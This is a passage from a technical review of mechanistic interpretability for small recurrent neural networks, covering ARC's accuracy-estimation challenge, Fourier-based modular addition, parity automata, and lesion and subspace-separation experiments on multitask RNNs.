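The trained network has 10 parameters and gets about one in 13,000 sequences wrong. ARC first rescales its units so that the input weights become +1 and −1, which leaves the outputs of a ReLU network unchanged. Every weight then has the same sign as in the handmade version, but the magnitudes are less regular. The self-connections lie between −1 and 0, and the cross-connections are at least 1.

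Each unit is either off or linear, so the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges around the origin. Within each wedge, the second logit minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers. In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is right. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁ where the correct answer changes, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal. ARC finds that they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

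The network therefore switches its answer slightly to one side of the true line, and it errs only on inputs in the thin gap between the two. Independent Gaussian inputs are equally likely to point in any direction of the plane, so the error rate is the gap's share of a full circle, which is 1/(2π × 2¹¹), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. ARC established this with a handful of calculations, whereas random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

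The surprise comes to about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four recurrent weights was larger than 1 in magnitude, which took 14 bits. Checking which coefficient was larger in each of four wedges added 4 bits. In two wedges, the coefficients were equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which added 11 bits per wedge. ARC argues that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. This is plausible, but nobody measured the amount of optimisation. Its upper limit is the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is 320 if each weight takes 32.

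Each wedge in this explanation describes the whole network under one pattern of active units, so the explanation doesn't divide the network into parts. The estimate adds up what happens in each wedge, which works because there are only six. The number of such regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights contain and more computation than sampling.

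### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is correct 98.5 per cent of the time. It is deep enough that ARC would not accept a region-by-region check as an explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights, which allow one calculation to cover several similar regions. ARC's two estimates use different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and they roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less has a full understanding of the network under surprise accounting, though it is less sure than for the two-unit network.

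The analysis also led to a handmade network of this kind with 99.99 per cent accuracy. This shows that someone knows how to solve the task with these components. It doesn't show why the trained network fails 1.5 per cent of the time, and an accuracy estimate has to predict that failure rate.

The 432-parameter network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is correct 95.3 per cent of the time. It has too many regions for the earlier approach, so ARC looked for features in the hidden state instead. It numbers the units from 0 to 15, and it found the first interpretable features in units 2 and 4. After rescaling, and with small weights rounded to zero, these follow two equations:

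unit 2 (next) = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

unit 4 (next) = ReLU(new input − unit 2 − unit 4)

Suppose the two activities add up to m, the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. When a new input x arrives, unit 2 becomes m and unit 4 becomes ReLU(x − m), which is the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is then the running maximum with x included. Both units start at zero, so by induction the sum is right at every step. Unit 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and unit 4 holds any increase since then.

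Units 6 and 7 read from this pair:

unit 7 (next) = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − new input)

unit 6 (next) = ReLU(unit 2 − new input)

Unit 7 therefore holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same with a maximum that is one step out of date, so its maximum leaves out the number just before the latest. Finally, unit 1 combines all four:

unit 1 (next) = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − new input)

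The term for unit 6 minus unit 7 corrects the maximum so that it leaves out one number, and by the next step that number lies two places before the latest. For the sequence 4, 6, 2, 1, the idealised units take these values:

| Latest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

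In the last row, unit 7 holds 5, which is the maximum, 6, minus the latest number, 1. Unit 1 leaves out the 6, so its maximum is 4 and its activity is 3. The difference of 2 between the units shows that 6 was the largest number and that the second largest is 2 smaller. Leaving out any other number would not have changed the maximum, which is why these leave-one-out maximums are useful for this task. ARC built a network by hand that uses 22 units to compute all ten of them and is correct 99 per cent of the time.

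These five units form a chain, and none of them receives a strong connection from the other 11 units, so the chain has the one-way separability described earlier. The equations include only 11 of the 80 recurrent weights that could feed into these five units, and the only feedback loop is between units 2 and 4.

Lesions inside that loop are again hard to interpret. If we delete unit 4, unit 2 receives no input and stays at zero, so the chain loses the maximum. If we delete unit 2, unit 4 compares each number only with its own previous activity, and the maximum is lost as well. The running maximum is clearly defined and located, but the two units compute it together.

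### Where the analysis stopped

ARC gives three reasons why it could not continue. Most of the remaining 11 units have denser connections, so following a few large weights no longer works. ARC also has not matched most of the trained units to units in its 22-unit handmade network. And its formulas are approximate, with errors that grow as it adds more complex units.

We should expect errors to grow, given the earlier calculation with weak connections. Unit 2 passes on its whole value at every step, so a disturbance persists unless something else removes it. For example, a stray incoming weight of 0.02 from a unit with a constant activity of 1 would raise the stored maximum by about 0.2 over ten steps if no new maximum arrived. The two largest of ten Gaussian numbers differ by only 0.54 on average. Rounding small weights to zero gives the right description of what the chain computes, but an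 estimate of its accuracy may depend on those weights.

Readers have taken the analysis somewhat further in informal comments, which are not peer reviewed, on the forums where ARC posted the challenge. One reader found that a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far closely predicts what the recurrent weights contribute to units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The coefficients in the sum depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. The fit accounts for 99.2 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.992), though R² is nearer 0.95 for some subsets.

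ARC's formulas imply a relation of this kind for three of the four units. For example, the recurrent input to unit 6 is the largest number so far, or the second-largest if the largest has only just arrived. The fit therefore supports ARC's account and extends it to unit 8. It doesn't explain how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position. The reader had also not yet examined the other units.

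Another reader, Martin Keane, reported that almost every ablation hurts accuracy badly, but he gave no figures. He also found that setting all inputs except the largest two to zero raises the network's accuracy to 100 per cent. This makes the network much easier to study, but it removes the errors that an estimate of 95.3 per cent has to account for. Those errors evidently depend on the other eight inputs.

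In Keane's account, the hidden state follows a spiral after the two large numbers have arrived, and the output weights translate the position along the spiral into a position in the sequence. The correct output also depends on which of the two numbers came first, since the same pair of positions can occur in either order. A second pattern, about a quarter as large as the spiral, shifts the output towards the correct position. Both patterns lie in nearly the same few directions of activity space, so deleting the subspace of one would also damage the other. By the definitions used so far, the two mechanisms have neither unit-level nor subspace-level modularity.

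Someone in the thread asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. He responded with a method for working out which units are active at each step. Once these are known, all the later steps combine into a single linear map, and two or three directions account for most of the variation in the logits. But the map is different for every ordered pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, which makes 90 different maps for ten positions. This moves the analysis back towards the region-by-region approach, though with more manageable regions.

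No one appears to have published a solution by October 2026. ARC said at the outset that even matching the efficiency of sampling on most of its larger networks would be a major breakthrough. ARC's later *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes estimates that beat sampling for feed-forward networks with random weights, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method assumes that activities are close to Gaussian, and training can make this assumption fail.

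ARC then launched a contest to improve the method, while acknowledging that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". Depth remains a problem even for random weights. In an informal account from August 2026, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who took part in the first phase, reported that approaches based on sampling still did better than purely analytic ones on networks with 32 layers.

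### Modular addition

Other small RNNs have been easier to explain. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained an RNN with 256 tanh units on addition modulo 113, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, then output the sum. Its recurrent weight matrix was unrestricted. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to add the rest correctly.

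The network adds numbers using sine and cosine waves. We can place a number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which a network can do by combining sines and cosines, because cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. Rangamani measured how strongly each frequency was present in the embedding (the table that turns input numbers into vectors), the hidden states and the output weights. The same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated in all three. Projections of the last hidden state matched waves in a + b with errors of at most 1.7 per cent.

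Each frequency needs two directions, one for its sine and one for its cosine, so six frequencies need 12. This is also the number of singular value components that the embedding, input and output matrices each need to keep accuracy at 100 per cent. In the output matrix, the components come in pairs, and a single frequency dominates each pair. Rangamani could therefore remove frequencies there one at a time, or one after another:

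| Frequency | Accuracy without this frequency | Accuracy without this and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

Removing all six frequencies reduces the network's accuracy to chance, 1 in 113, but if a researcher removed only one at a time, none would seem to matter.

The arithmetic of waves suggests why. With a perfect wave of any one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so even a small error can change the result. The closest wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding several frequencies gives the correct answer a larger lead. The frequencies are thus parallel versions of one calculation, and combining them makes the result less sensitive to error. They are separate parts in that each has its own directions in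 the output layer, but removing one does not remove any function.

The frequencies are also harder to separate inside the recurrence. The recurrent matrix needs 32 components, more than twice as many as the other matrices, and Rangamani found no clear match between its components and the frequencies. The same was true of the embedding and input matrices. The first component of the embedding, for example, mixes frequencies 47 and 29. Removing everything related to one frequency from these earlier layers also weakened others. All the clean lesions in the table are to the output layer, which is outside the feedback loop.

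Rangamani describes the result as a complete account of how the network solves the task. The result held when he repeated the training with more data, although the number of frequencies varied between six and eight. By ARC's standard the account is still incomplete, because it doesn't predict from the weights that accuracy will be 100 per cent, or that it will fall to 87.3 per cent without three of the frequencies.

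### Streaming parity

In the streaming parity task, an RNN reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) describes a network of 100 fully connected ReLU units trained on every string of up to ten digits. After training, its answers were correct for strings of up to 10,000 digits.

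van Rossem and Saxe explain this with a finite automaton, which is a list of states together with an output for each state and a rule for which state follows each input. Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them, and a 0 changes nothing. To extract an automaton from the network, they treat the hidden state after each string as a separate state. If two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network will respond identically to whatever comes next, so the two count as one.

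They repeated this throughout training. At first the network built a tree, with a separate state for nearly every training string. Once the network fitted the training data, the states began to merge. When enough had merged that every digit led to an existing state, the automaton became finite and the network suddenly worked for strings of all lengths. The final automaton had far more than two states, but a standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to exactly "even" and "odd".

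Training doesn't directly reward merging, but the theory explains why it happens. If two hidden states are close together and need the same outputs, and one already produces them, moving the other closer reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. The theory also predicts that merging requires enough data and small initial weights, and the experiments showed a sharp boundary. Networks with too little data or initial weights that were too large still fitted the training strings but performed at chance on longer ones.

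An automaton state is one pattern of activity across all 100 units, not a circuit or module that can be isolated. The analysis divides up the network's possible histories instead of its components, so it does not require working out which units do what. The feedback that makes units hard to separate helps here, because the hidden state contains everything about the past that can affect the future.

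Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results to those for parity on tasks they generated from random automata, and when they replaced ReLU with tanh. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated a related approach with a program that converts a trained RNN into a finite state machine and then into Python code. The program solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks that an RNN can learn.

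### Task structure and density

ARC's network was harder to understand than the parity and addition networks, but size and full connectivity alone do not explain why. It has 256 recurrent weights, while the parity network has 10,000 and the addition network has 65,536. All three architectures allow every unit to connect to every other, although neither paper on the larger networks reports how many of those weights were large after training.

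The tasks differ more. A parity network has to store one bit. Modular addition has a finite number of inputs and a symmetry, since increasing one number by 5 always moves the answer 5 places round the circle. Waves are a natural way to express this symmetry. To find the second-largest of ten numbers, a network must store the two largest values so far and their positions. The values are continuous, so no finite list of states is enough. Van Rossem and Saxe warn that automata may give an incomplete picture for continuous data. Their random automata are the best evidence that task structure matters, because the tasks varied while the kind of network stayed the same.

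Task structure does not guarantee that a network will form a finite automaton either. A parity network with large initial weights fits the training data without forming one, although it has the same task and connectivity as parity networks that do. Only the training conditions differ.

The denser units in ARC's network were harder to explain. ARC could describe only the five units with few incoming connections. The density might result from crowding. ARC's hand-built method for computing all ten leave-one-out maximums needed 22 units, and the trained network has only 16 for the whole task, so it may have had to use the same units for several purposes. The addition network, by contrast, had 256 units for a task that needs about a dozen directions at its output. If crowding is the cause, a wider network could be easier to explain despite having more weights.

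The successful explanations also met a lower standard than ARC's. Rangamani tested his account by fitting waves to activity and removing frequencies. By that standard, the formulas for five of ARC's units and the close linear fit for a sixth would look like substantial progress. The parity automaton comes nearer to what ARC asks for. If the merged hidden states are truly identical, the automaton implies perfect accuracy at every length, although finding the states still requires running the network on many strings.

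One could distinguish between these explanations by training networks of different widths on the second-largest task, with and without a penalty that makes the recurrent weights sparse, and attempting the same accuracy estimate for each.

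## Lesion experiments on networks trained for many tasks

Lesioning a network that performs only one task can show that the damaged part matters, but not that it matters for one function but not another. Researchers can test for this by training a single RNN on many tasks, removing part of it and retesting it on each task. Much of this work builds on Yang and colleagues, who trained one network on 20 related tasks in 2019, as Driscoll and colleagues recount.

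Each trial lasts a few simulated seconds. The network receives a rule input that identifies the task, a fixation signal that means "wait", and one or two stimuli, usually directions on a circle. It then has to output a direction. In the Go task the correct response is the direction of the stimulus, and in the Anti task it is the opposite direction. Other tasks add a memory delay, or require the network to judge which of two stimuli is stronger or whether they match. All the tasks use the same recurrent weights, and nothing in the architecture assigns particular units to particular tasks.

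Driscoll and colleagues used 15 tasks, which are now part of the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a public collection of simulated data for testing models of neural dynamics. Saha and colleagues used 11. The main networks have 128 or 256 units and are dense in the sense that every unit may connect to every other. The lesion results concern activity and accuracy, so we can't tell from them how many of the recurrent weights stayed large after training.

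### Clusters of units

Before lesioning anything, one has to decide which units to remove together. Yang and colleagues grouped units by how much their activity varied with the stimulus in each task. If a unit does the same thing whatever the stimulus is, it carries no information about the stimulus in that task. To compare two tasks, A and B, they used the fractional task variance (FTV) of each unit i:

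FTVᵢ(A, B) = (Var_A(hᵢ) − Var_B(hᵢ)) / (Var_A(hᵢ) + Var_B(hᵢ))

Here Var_A(hᵢ) is the variance of the unit's activity across the stimuli of task A. The FTV is +1 if the unit varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A unit with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B has an FTV of 0.8. Saha and colleagues call a unit specialised if its FTV is above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other.

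In networks with softplus units, Yang and colleagues found clusters of units whose activity varied in the same subset of tasks. One network gave a particularly clear result on two context-dependent tasks, in which it receives stimuli in two modalities, such as motion and colour, and has to ignore one of them. Removing one cluster ruined the task that relied on the first modality and spared the other tasks. Removing a second cluster did the same for the task that relied on the second modality. Removing a third harmed every decision task.

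The weights may explain the lesion results. Each of the first two groups excited itself, inhibited the other and excited the third. The network therefore had two separate stages for selecting an input and one shared stage for making a decision. This explanation is better than one based on the lesions alone because it describes how the groups interact.

Yang and colleagues then trained networks with 256 different combinations of settings. The activation function affected the number of clusters most. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or ReLU units had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh or rectified tanh units (tanh with negative values set to zero) had two, the fewest the clustering method could return. In the tanh networks, most units' activity varied about equally in both tasks of a pair.

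Yang and colleagues' result became the standard case against separable circuits in tanh networks, but the evidence was narrow. None of the plain RNNs with tanh units learned all 20 tasks, so Yang and colleagues compared task pairs in gated networks instead. They also did not claim that networks without clusters had no structure, and suggested that analysing the activity space of such networks might be more useful than analysing their individual units.

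The result for rectified tanh is harder to interpret because its activity cannot be negative, which should favour specialised units according to the efficiency argument given earlier. Driscoll and colleagues also found that units were more selective in networks with nonnegative activation functions, including rectified tanh, than in tanh networks. The two results may not conflict, because Driscoll and colleagues measured how many of a unit's task variances were close to zero, whereas Yang and colleagues counted clusters. Still, the difference means that counting clusters is a poor substitute for a lesion experiment.

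When Yang and colleagues taught the tasks one after another and protected the weights that earlier tasks needed, the units for the two context-dependent tasks became much more mixed, like those in the monkey recordings mentioned earlier. So even a softplus network need not have a separate group of units for each of these tasks.

### Lesions to weights

Two tasks can use the same units but different connections, so a lesion to those units would harm both. Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for the weights that each task uses. They trained a network, froze it, and learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one task while penalizing each weight it kept. They could then test the remaining network on another task, or invert the mask to remove the weights that the first task needed.

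They distinguished between specialisation, in which a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, in which it uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. To test for reuse, they trained an LSTM to perform two additions modulo 100, a + b and c + d. The two sums had separate input and output units. A network that reused its weights would have one adder for both, but the LSTM learned two:

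| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Mask learned for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All weights outside that mask | 2% | 100% |
| Mask learned for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All weights outside that mask | 99% | 2% |

Guessing gives 1 per cent accuracy, so this is a nearly perfect double dissociation. It is also fairly convincing evidence of separate parts, because the weights outside the first mask computed c + d perfectly even though nobody had optimised them for it. But both parts perform the same function, addition. If we didn't know what the tasks were, we might take the dissociation as evidence that the network performs two different kinds of computation. The result was the same when the LSTM received one pair of numbers at a time, which removed any need to compute both sums at once.

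The results were less clear-cut in the test for specialisation, where the LSTM had to add or multiply two numbers using the same input and output units for both operations. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When Csordás and colleagues kept only the weights for one operation and requested the other, the LSTM tended to give invalid outputs. A feed-forward network tested the same way performed the operation whose weights it still had. They infer that the two operations were more intertwined in the LSTM than in the feed-forward network.

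In these experiments, weight sharing depended more on where data entered and left the network than on whether the computations were alike. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because the same weights must both route and transform data. To reuse an adder, a network must learn to bring both pairs of numbers to it and send the results to different places, which may be harder than learning addition a second time.

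### Lesions to dynamical motifs

The cognitive tasks share inputs and outputs from the start, and Driscoll and colleagues found a great deal of reuse across them. They divided every task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, because each change of input gives the network a different set of fixed points. They clustered the units by how much each unit's activity varied in each period. The clusters corresponded to steps common to several tasks, such as remembering a direction or preparing an opposite response.

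Next, they set the output of a cluster to zero for a whole trial and retested all 15 tasks. They give six examples from a softplus network with 128 units. The lesions targeted delayed responses, Anti stimuli, each of the two stimulus modalities, memory for a category and memory for a direction. In each case, performance fell on the tasks that needed the corresponding motif and was mostly unaffected on the others.

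In the delayed-response task, for example, the network's activity lies on a ring of fixed points while it remembers a direction. The ring lies in dimensions of activity space that do not affect the output, so the network can remember the direction without responding early. When the fixation signal goes off, the ring rotates into dimensions that do affect the output. After the delayed-response lesion, the fixed points during the stimulus period hardly moved, but the ring no longer rotated properly during the response period. The network still processed the stimulus but could not turn its memory into a response.

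By comparing the fixed points before and after the lesion, Driscoll and colleagues could identify which step failed and explain why another step in the same trial survived. A drop in accuracy alone would only have shown that the cluster mattered for delayed responses. They found the result surprising because the network could have connected every unit to every other and they had not trained it to be modular.

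The match between clusters and motifs is approximate. The number of clusters depends on an arbitrary threshold, and Driscoll and colleagues had to combine two neighbouring clusters for both memory lesions. All six examples come from one network. The researchers describe the link between clusters and motifs as a limitation that future studies should address.

They also tested whether the motifs could be recombined, which a lesion cannot show. They trained a network on other tasks, froze it, and taught it a new task, MemoryAnti, by training only one new set of rule-input weights. MemoryAnti requires the network to remember a stimulus and respond in the opposite direction. A network that had learned one task with an Anti response and another with a memory delay learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as a network that had learned all 14 other tasks. Without earlier training on Anti responses, learning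 was much slower and sometimes failed. Since the recurrent weights did not change, the new input must have recruited dynamics that the frozen network could already produce.

Some tasks shared less with the others. For example, two tasks that required comparing successive stimuli had periods unlike those of any other task, and the network learned them less well by this method. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar pattern in 20 networks trained on five tasks. When the networks received the rule for each task, their activity occupied largely overlapping subspaces for four of the tasks. The fifth task required working memory because it presented its options one after another, and its subspace was nearly perpendicular to the others. Separability therefore seems to depend heavily on which tasks one compares.

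Driscoll and colleagues also found shared motifs in tanh networks. Task periods that resembled each other in softplus networks also did so in tanh networks, although the tanh units were mixed. They concluded that the tanh networks had similar clusters that did not line up with individual units. But all their lesions removed units, so they did not show that a lesion could damage one of these clusters and spare the rest.

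### Lesions to subspaces in tanh networks

Saha and colleagues later trained RNNs with 256 softplus or tanh units on 11 of the cognitive tasks, and both kinds reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on every task. They mainly compared Anti with DM1, a task in which the network sees two stimuli and has to report the direction of the stronger one. By the FTV criterion, 74 per cent of units in the softplus network were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with only 30 per cent in the tanh network.

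The search for separate subspaces used a learned matrix Q to rewrite the hidden state h as z = Qh, with one block of coordinates for task A, one for task B and a residual. Q was judged by how well two linear readouts could produce the correct output for each task from that task's block alone. The search therefore looked for subspaces that contain enough information for each task, rather than subspaces whose removal has selective effects.

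They compared three kinds of Q, one for each of the nested kinds of modularity described earlier: permutations of the units, orthogonal matrices (rotations) and invertible matrices (which may skew the axes). They limited how much an invertible matrix could stretch some directions relative to others. As a baseline, they also divided the units directly by FTV.

The lesion test runs the full network on new trials. At every time step, the program computes z, sets one task's block to zero, converts the result back into unit activities and continues the run from there.

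Saha and colleagues score the outcome with a double dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = max( min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0 )

Δ₁ˢᵉˡ and Δ₂ˢᵉˡ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two lesions are meant to impair, and Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ and Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ are the drops on the tasks they are meant to spare. The index is the smaller of the first two drops minus the larger of the last two, or zero if the difference is negative.

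| How the hidden state is divided | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation of the units | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal matrix | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing units specialised for one task harmed the other task at least as much as the target task, and searching for a better grouping of units barely helped. A rotation revealed a clear double dissociation. This supports Driscoll and her co-authors' suggestion that tanh networks have structure that does not align with their units, at least for this pair of tasks.

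The index has a practical maximum of about 0.8. A response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target on either side, so a random direction is right 20 per cent of the time. A lesion that reduces a perfect network to guessing therefore lowers its accuracy by 80 percentage points. The softplus network's 0.73 is close to this maximum, while the tanh network's 0.47 is well below it.

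The wide tolerance also means that a lesion can impair a task without lowering its accuracy. For example, accuracy could stay the same even if a lesion shifted every response by 30 degrees. Comparing response directions instead of the percentage correct would measure collateral damage better.

The scores for the invertible matrix are also favourable, because they match the highest values that Saha and colleagues report across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried. Each more flexible search began from a less flexible solution, and the program kept whichever version did best on an approximate measure of dissociation, so the procedure itself produces some increase from one level to the next. This can't explain the whole result, since a search can only keep a better subspace if one exists, but a small difference such as the one between 0.37 and 0.47 deserves little weight.

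### Pairs of tasks that share computation

Anti and DM1 are the easiest kind of pair to separate. Saha and colleagues chose them because Anti requires reversing a direction and DM1 requires comparing two strengths, so the tasks share no central computation. Both still use the same output units and require the network to turn a direction into a response.

The appendix covers two other pairs. One combines DM1 with DlyDM1, which asks for the same comparison but puts a delay between the stimuli. The other combines DM1 with CtxDM1, which asks for the same comparison in one modality while the network ignores another. These are the best scores for any invertible matrix:

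| Pair | Relation between the tasks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | Different computations | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM1 and DlyDM1 | The second adds memory to the first | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM1 and CtxDM1 | The second adds selection of a modality | 0.048 | 0.002 |

Both related pairs also failed almost completely in the softplus network, so the cause is not specific to tanh. In the tanh network, two tasks with little in common could be separated, but two pairs with a shared core could not. This table covers only three of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven tasks, which is too few to conclude that tanh networks generally keep their tasks in separate subspaces.

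A network with perfectly separate modules can also have a DDI of zero. Suppose a network has one module for comparing stimuli and another for memory. Removing the memory module lowers DlyDM1 accuracy by 70 points and leaves DM1 intact, while removing the comparison module lowers accuracy on both tasks by 70 points. The weaker intended effect and the larger side effect are both 0.7, so the DDI is zero.

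This is the one-way dependence described earlier, in which one part needs another but not the reverse. Driscoll and her co-authors could find such shared parts because they grouped units by steps within tasks and then tested many tasks. A method that starts with two whole tasks and looks for a private subspace for each will miss them. If most tasks are built from reusable motifs, double dissociations between whole tasks should be rare.

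Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on the context-dependent motion and colour task described earlier, which they call the Mante task. They treated motion trials and colour trials as the two functions to separate, and obtained these average accuracies:

| Lesion | Motion trials | Colour trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
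| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The motion lesion lowers accuracy by 36.4 points on motion trials and by 3.6 points on colour trials. The colour lesion lowers it by 31.4 points on colour trials and by 2.6 points on motion trials. The DDI from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Each trial has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy and the highest DDI one could expect is about 0.37. Relative to the highest DDI expected for each pair, this dissociation is stronger than the 0.47 for Anti and DM1.

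The separation between motion and colour in the tanh networks appeared only with an invertible matrix, which allows skewed axes. With a permutation or a rotation, the DDI was not much above zero for subspaces of two to 50 directions. With an invertible matrix, it rose until each subspace had about 15 to 20 directions and then levelled off. The tanh networks therefore did not all have the same kind of modularity, since a rotation was enough to reveal the separation between Anti and DM1.

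Whether a map is a rotation or skewed affects what a lesion removes. Suppose the network stores two quantities along directions 30 degrees apart. If we remove all activity along the first direction by orthogonal projection, we also halve the signal for the second. With skewed axes, we can set the first quantity to zero and leave the second unchanged, but we need to know both directions.

An older method gave misleading results on the same networks. It uses regression to find the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. The two directions were nearly perpendicular and accounted for about 77 and 76 per cent of the variance in the two signals, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore predict a signal accurately even when the network hardly depends on it, because the same information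 is available elsewhere.

### Could the search create the separation?

A flexible enough search might construct a pair of subspaces that dissociate even in a network with no such organisation, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. For each of the ten Mante networks, they generated 100 random matrices that stretched the activity space by the same amounts as the learned matrix but in random directions. They also repeated the search five times per network after shuffling the correct answers between trials.

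| Matrix | Average DDI |
|---|---|
| Learned with the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
| Learned with shuffled answers | 0.010 |

No random or shuffled matrix scored as high as the learned matrix for the same network. Stretching and skewing the space is therefore not enough to produce a dissociation.

These controls don't rule out the possibility that the search could divide a single shared mechanism into two pieces that look independent. A random subspace with 15 of 256 directions contains only a small part of the activity that matters for any task, so removing it may have little effect on performance. A search with shuffled answers isn't guided toward important directions either. Both controls could score near zero because they damage neither task.

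The related pairs of tasks are a better control for that. For these pairs, the search had the correct answers and could find directions that mattered for each task, but it still failed to separate the tasks. Saha and colleagues ran a similar test on a vision model without recurrence. Their method separated an image's content from its style but not from its category, which the content already determines.

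They did not run the random and shuffled controls on the networks trained for Anti and DM1, which produced the best-known tanh result. They also report the spread across ten networks for the Mante task but only single scores for Anti and DM1. Repeating the controls on these networks would be easy. An even more informative test would be to divide one task arbitrarily, for example into trials with stimuli on the left and on the right, and see whether the method finds a separate subspace for each half. If it did, a high DDI could mean either that the network has two mechanisms or that one mechanism receives two ranges of input. A successful search can also have several equally good solutions, a problem that affects decompositions in general.

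### Mechanisms inside a task's subspace

Even the successful separation in the Mante networks is incomplete, because removing the residual lowered accuracy on both kinds of trial by about 15 points. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual contains or supports task information that is shared or redundant. If each of the other subspaces has 15 directions, the residual has 226, so most of the activity space is outside the two modules.

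Sharing seems to fit the figures better than a backup does. If the residual contained a working backup of the motion computation, the network should still have done better than chance after losing its motion subspace, but accuracy fell to 50.8 per cent. The residual apparently helps with both kinds of trial without being able to support motion trials by itself. However, a backup that depended on feedback from the motion subspace would give the same result, so the lesion does not rule out a backup.

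Finding where in activity space a task takes place also doesn't show how the network performs it. To solve Anti, for example, a network has to turn a direction into its opposite. If it represents the direction by a cosine and a sine, it could reverse the sign of both as soon as the stimulus arrives. It could instead store the original direction and reverse it when it responds, or gradually rotate its activity by 180 degrees. All three mechanisms could occupy the same subspace, and removing that subspace would then abolish Anti and spare DM1 whichever mechanism the network used.

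The lesions to DM1 are similarly ambiguous. After a rotation, the softplus network scored 0.73, which means each lesion reduced accuracy on its target task by at least 73 percentage points, so accuracy on DM1 was no higher than 27 per cent. A network that had lost only the ability to compare the stimuli could still pick one at random and be right half the time. The lesion evidently disrupted more than the comparison, perhaps including the directions themselves or the response. The separate subspace for DM1 contains several steps, and the DDI does not measure how they fit together.

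Within such a subspace, every direction may feed back into every other. Lesioning smaller pieces of it could help, but only if the steps of a computation use different directions. If successive steps use the same directions, the lesion has to be limited to particular times. Saha and colleagues ablated at every time step, so they could not tell whether a network had forgotten a stimulus or failed to respond to it. Driscoll and her co-authors could tell these apart in softplus networks because they examined the fixed points separately for each period. No one appears to have combined the two approaches by learning a subspace for a motif such as memory in a tanh network, removing it only during the memory period, and testing every task that should need it.

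The method is also limited to two tasks at a time. The subspace that separates Anti from DM1 may overlap with whatever the network uses for Go, and a search that paired Anti with Go might produce a different subspace for Anti. Saha and colleagues leave open whether their approach extends to more than two functions. Dividing the whole network into parts would require the subspaces from different comparisons to be consistent with each other. The same lesions would also have to affect the nine tasks outside the pair as expected from the proposed division.

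## Low-dimensional dynamics and the connections they leave out

Neuroscientists often start by studying how a network's activity changes over time, rather than with lesions. They look for where in activity space the hidden state settles, slows down or turns towards one outcome rather than another. This kind of explanation doesn't assign functions to individual units, so it is the main alternative to naming circuits in a dense network.

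### Fixed-point analysis

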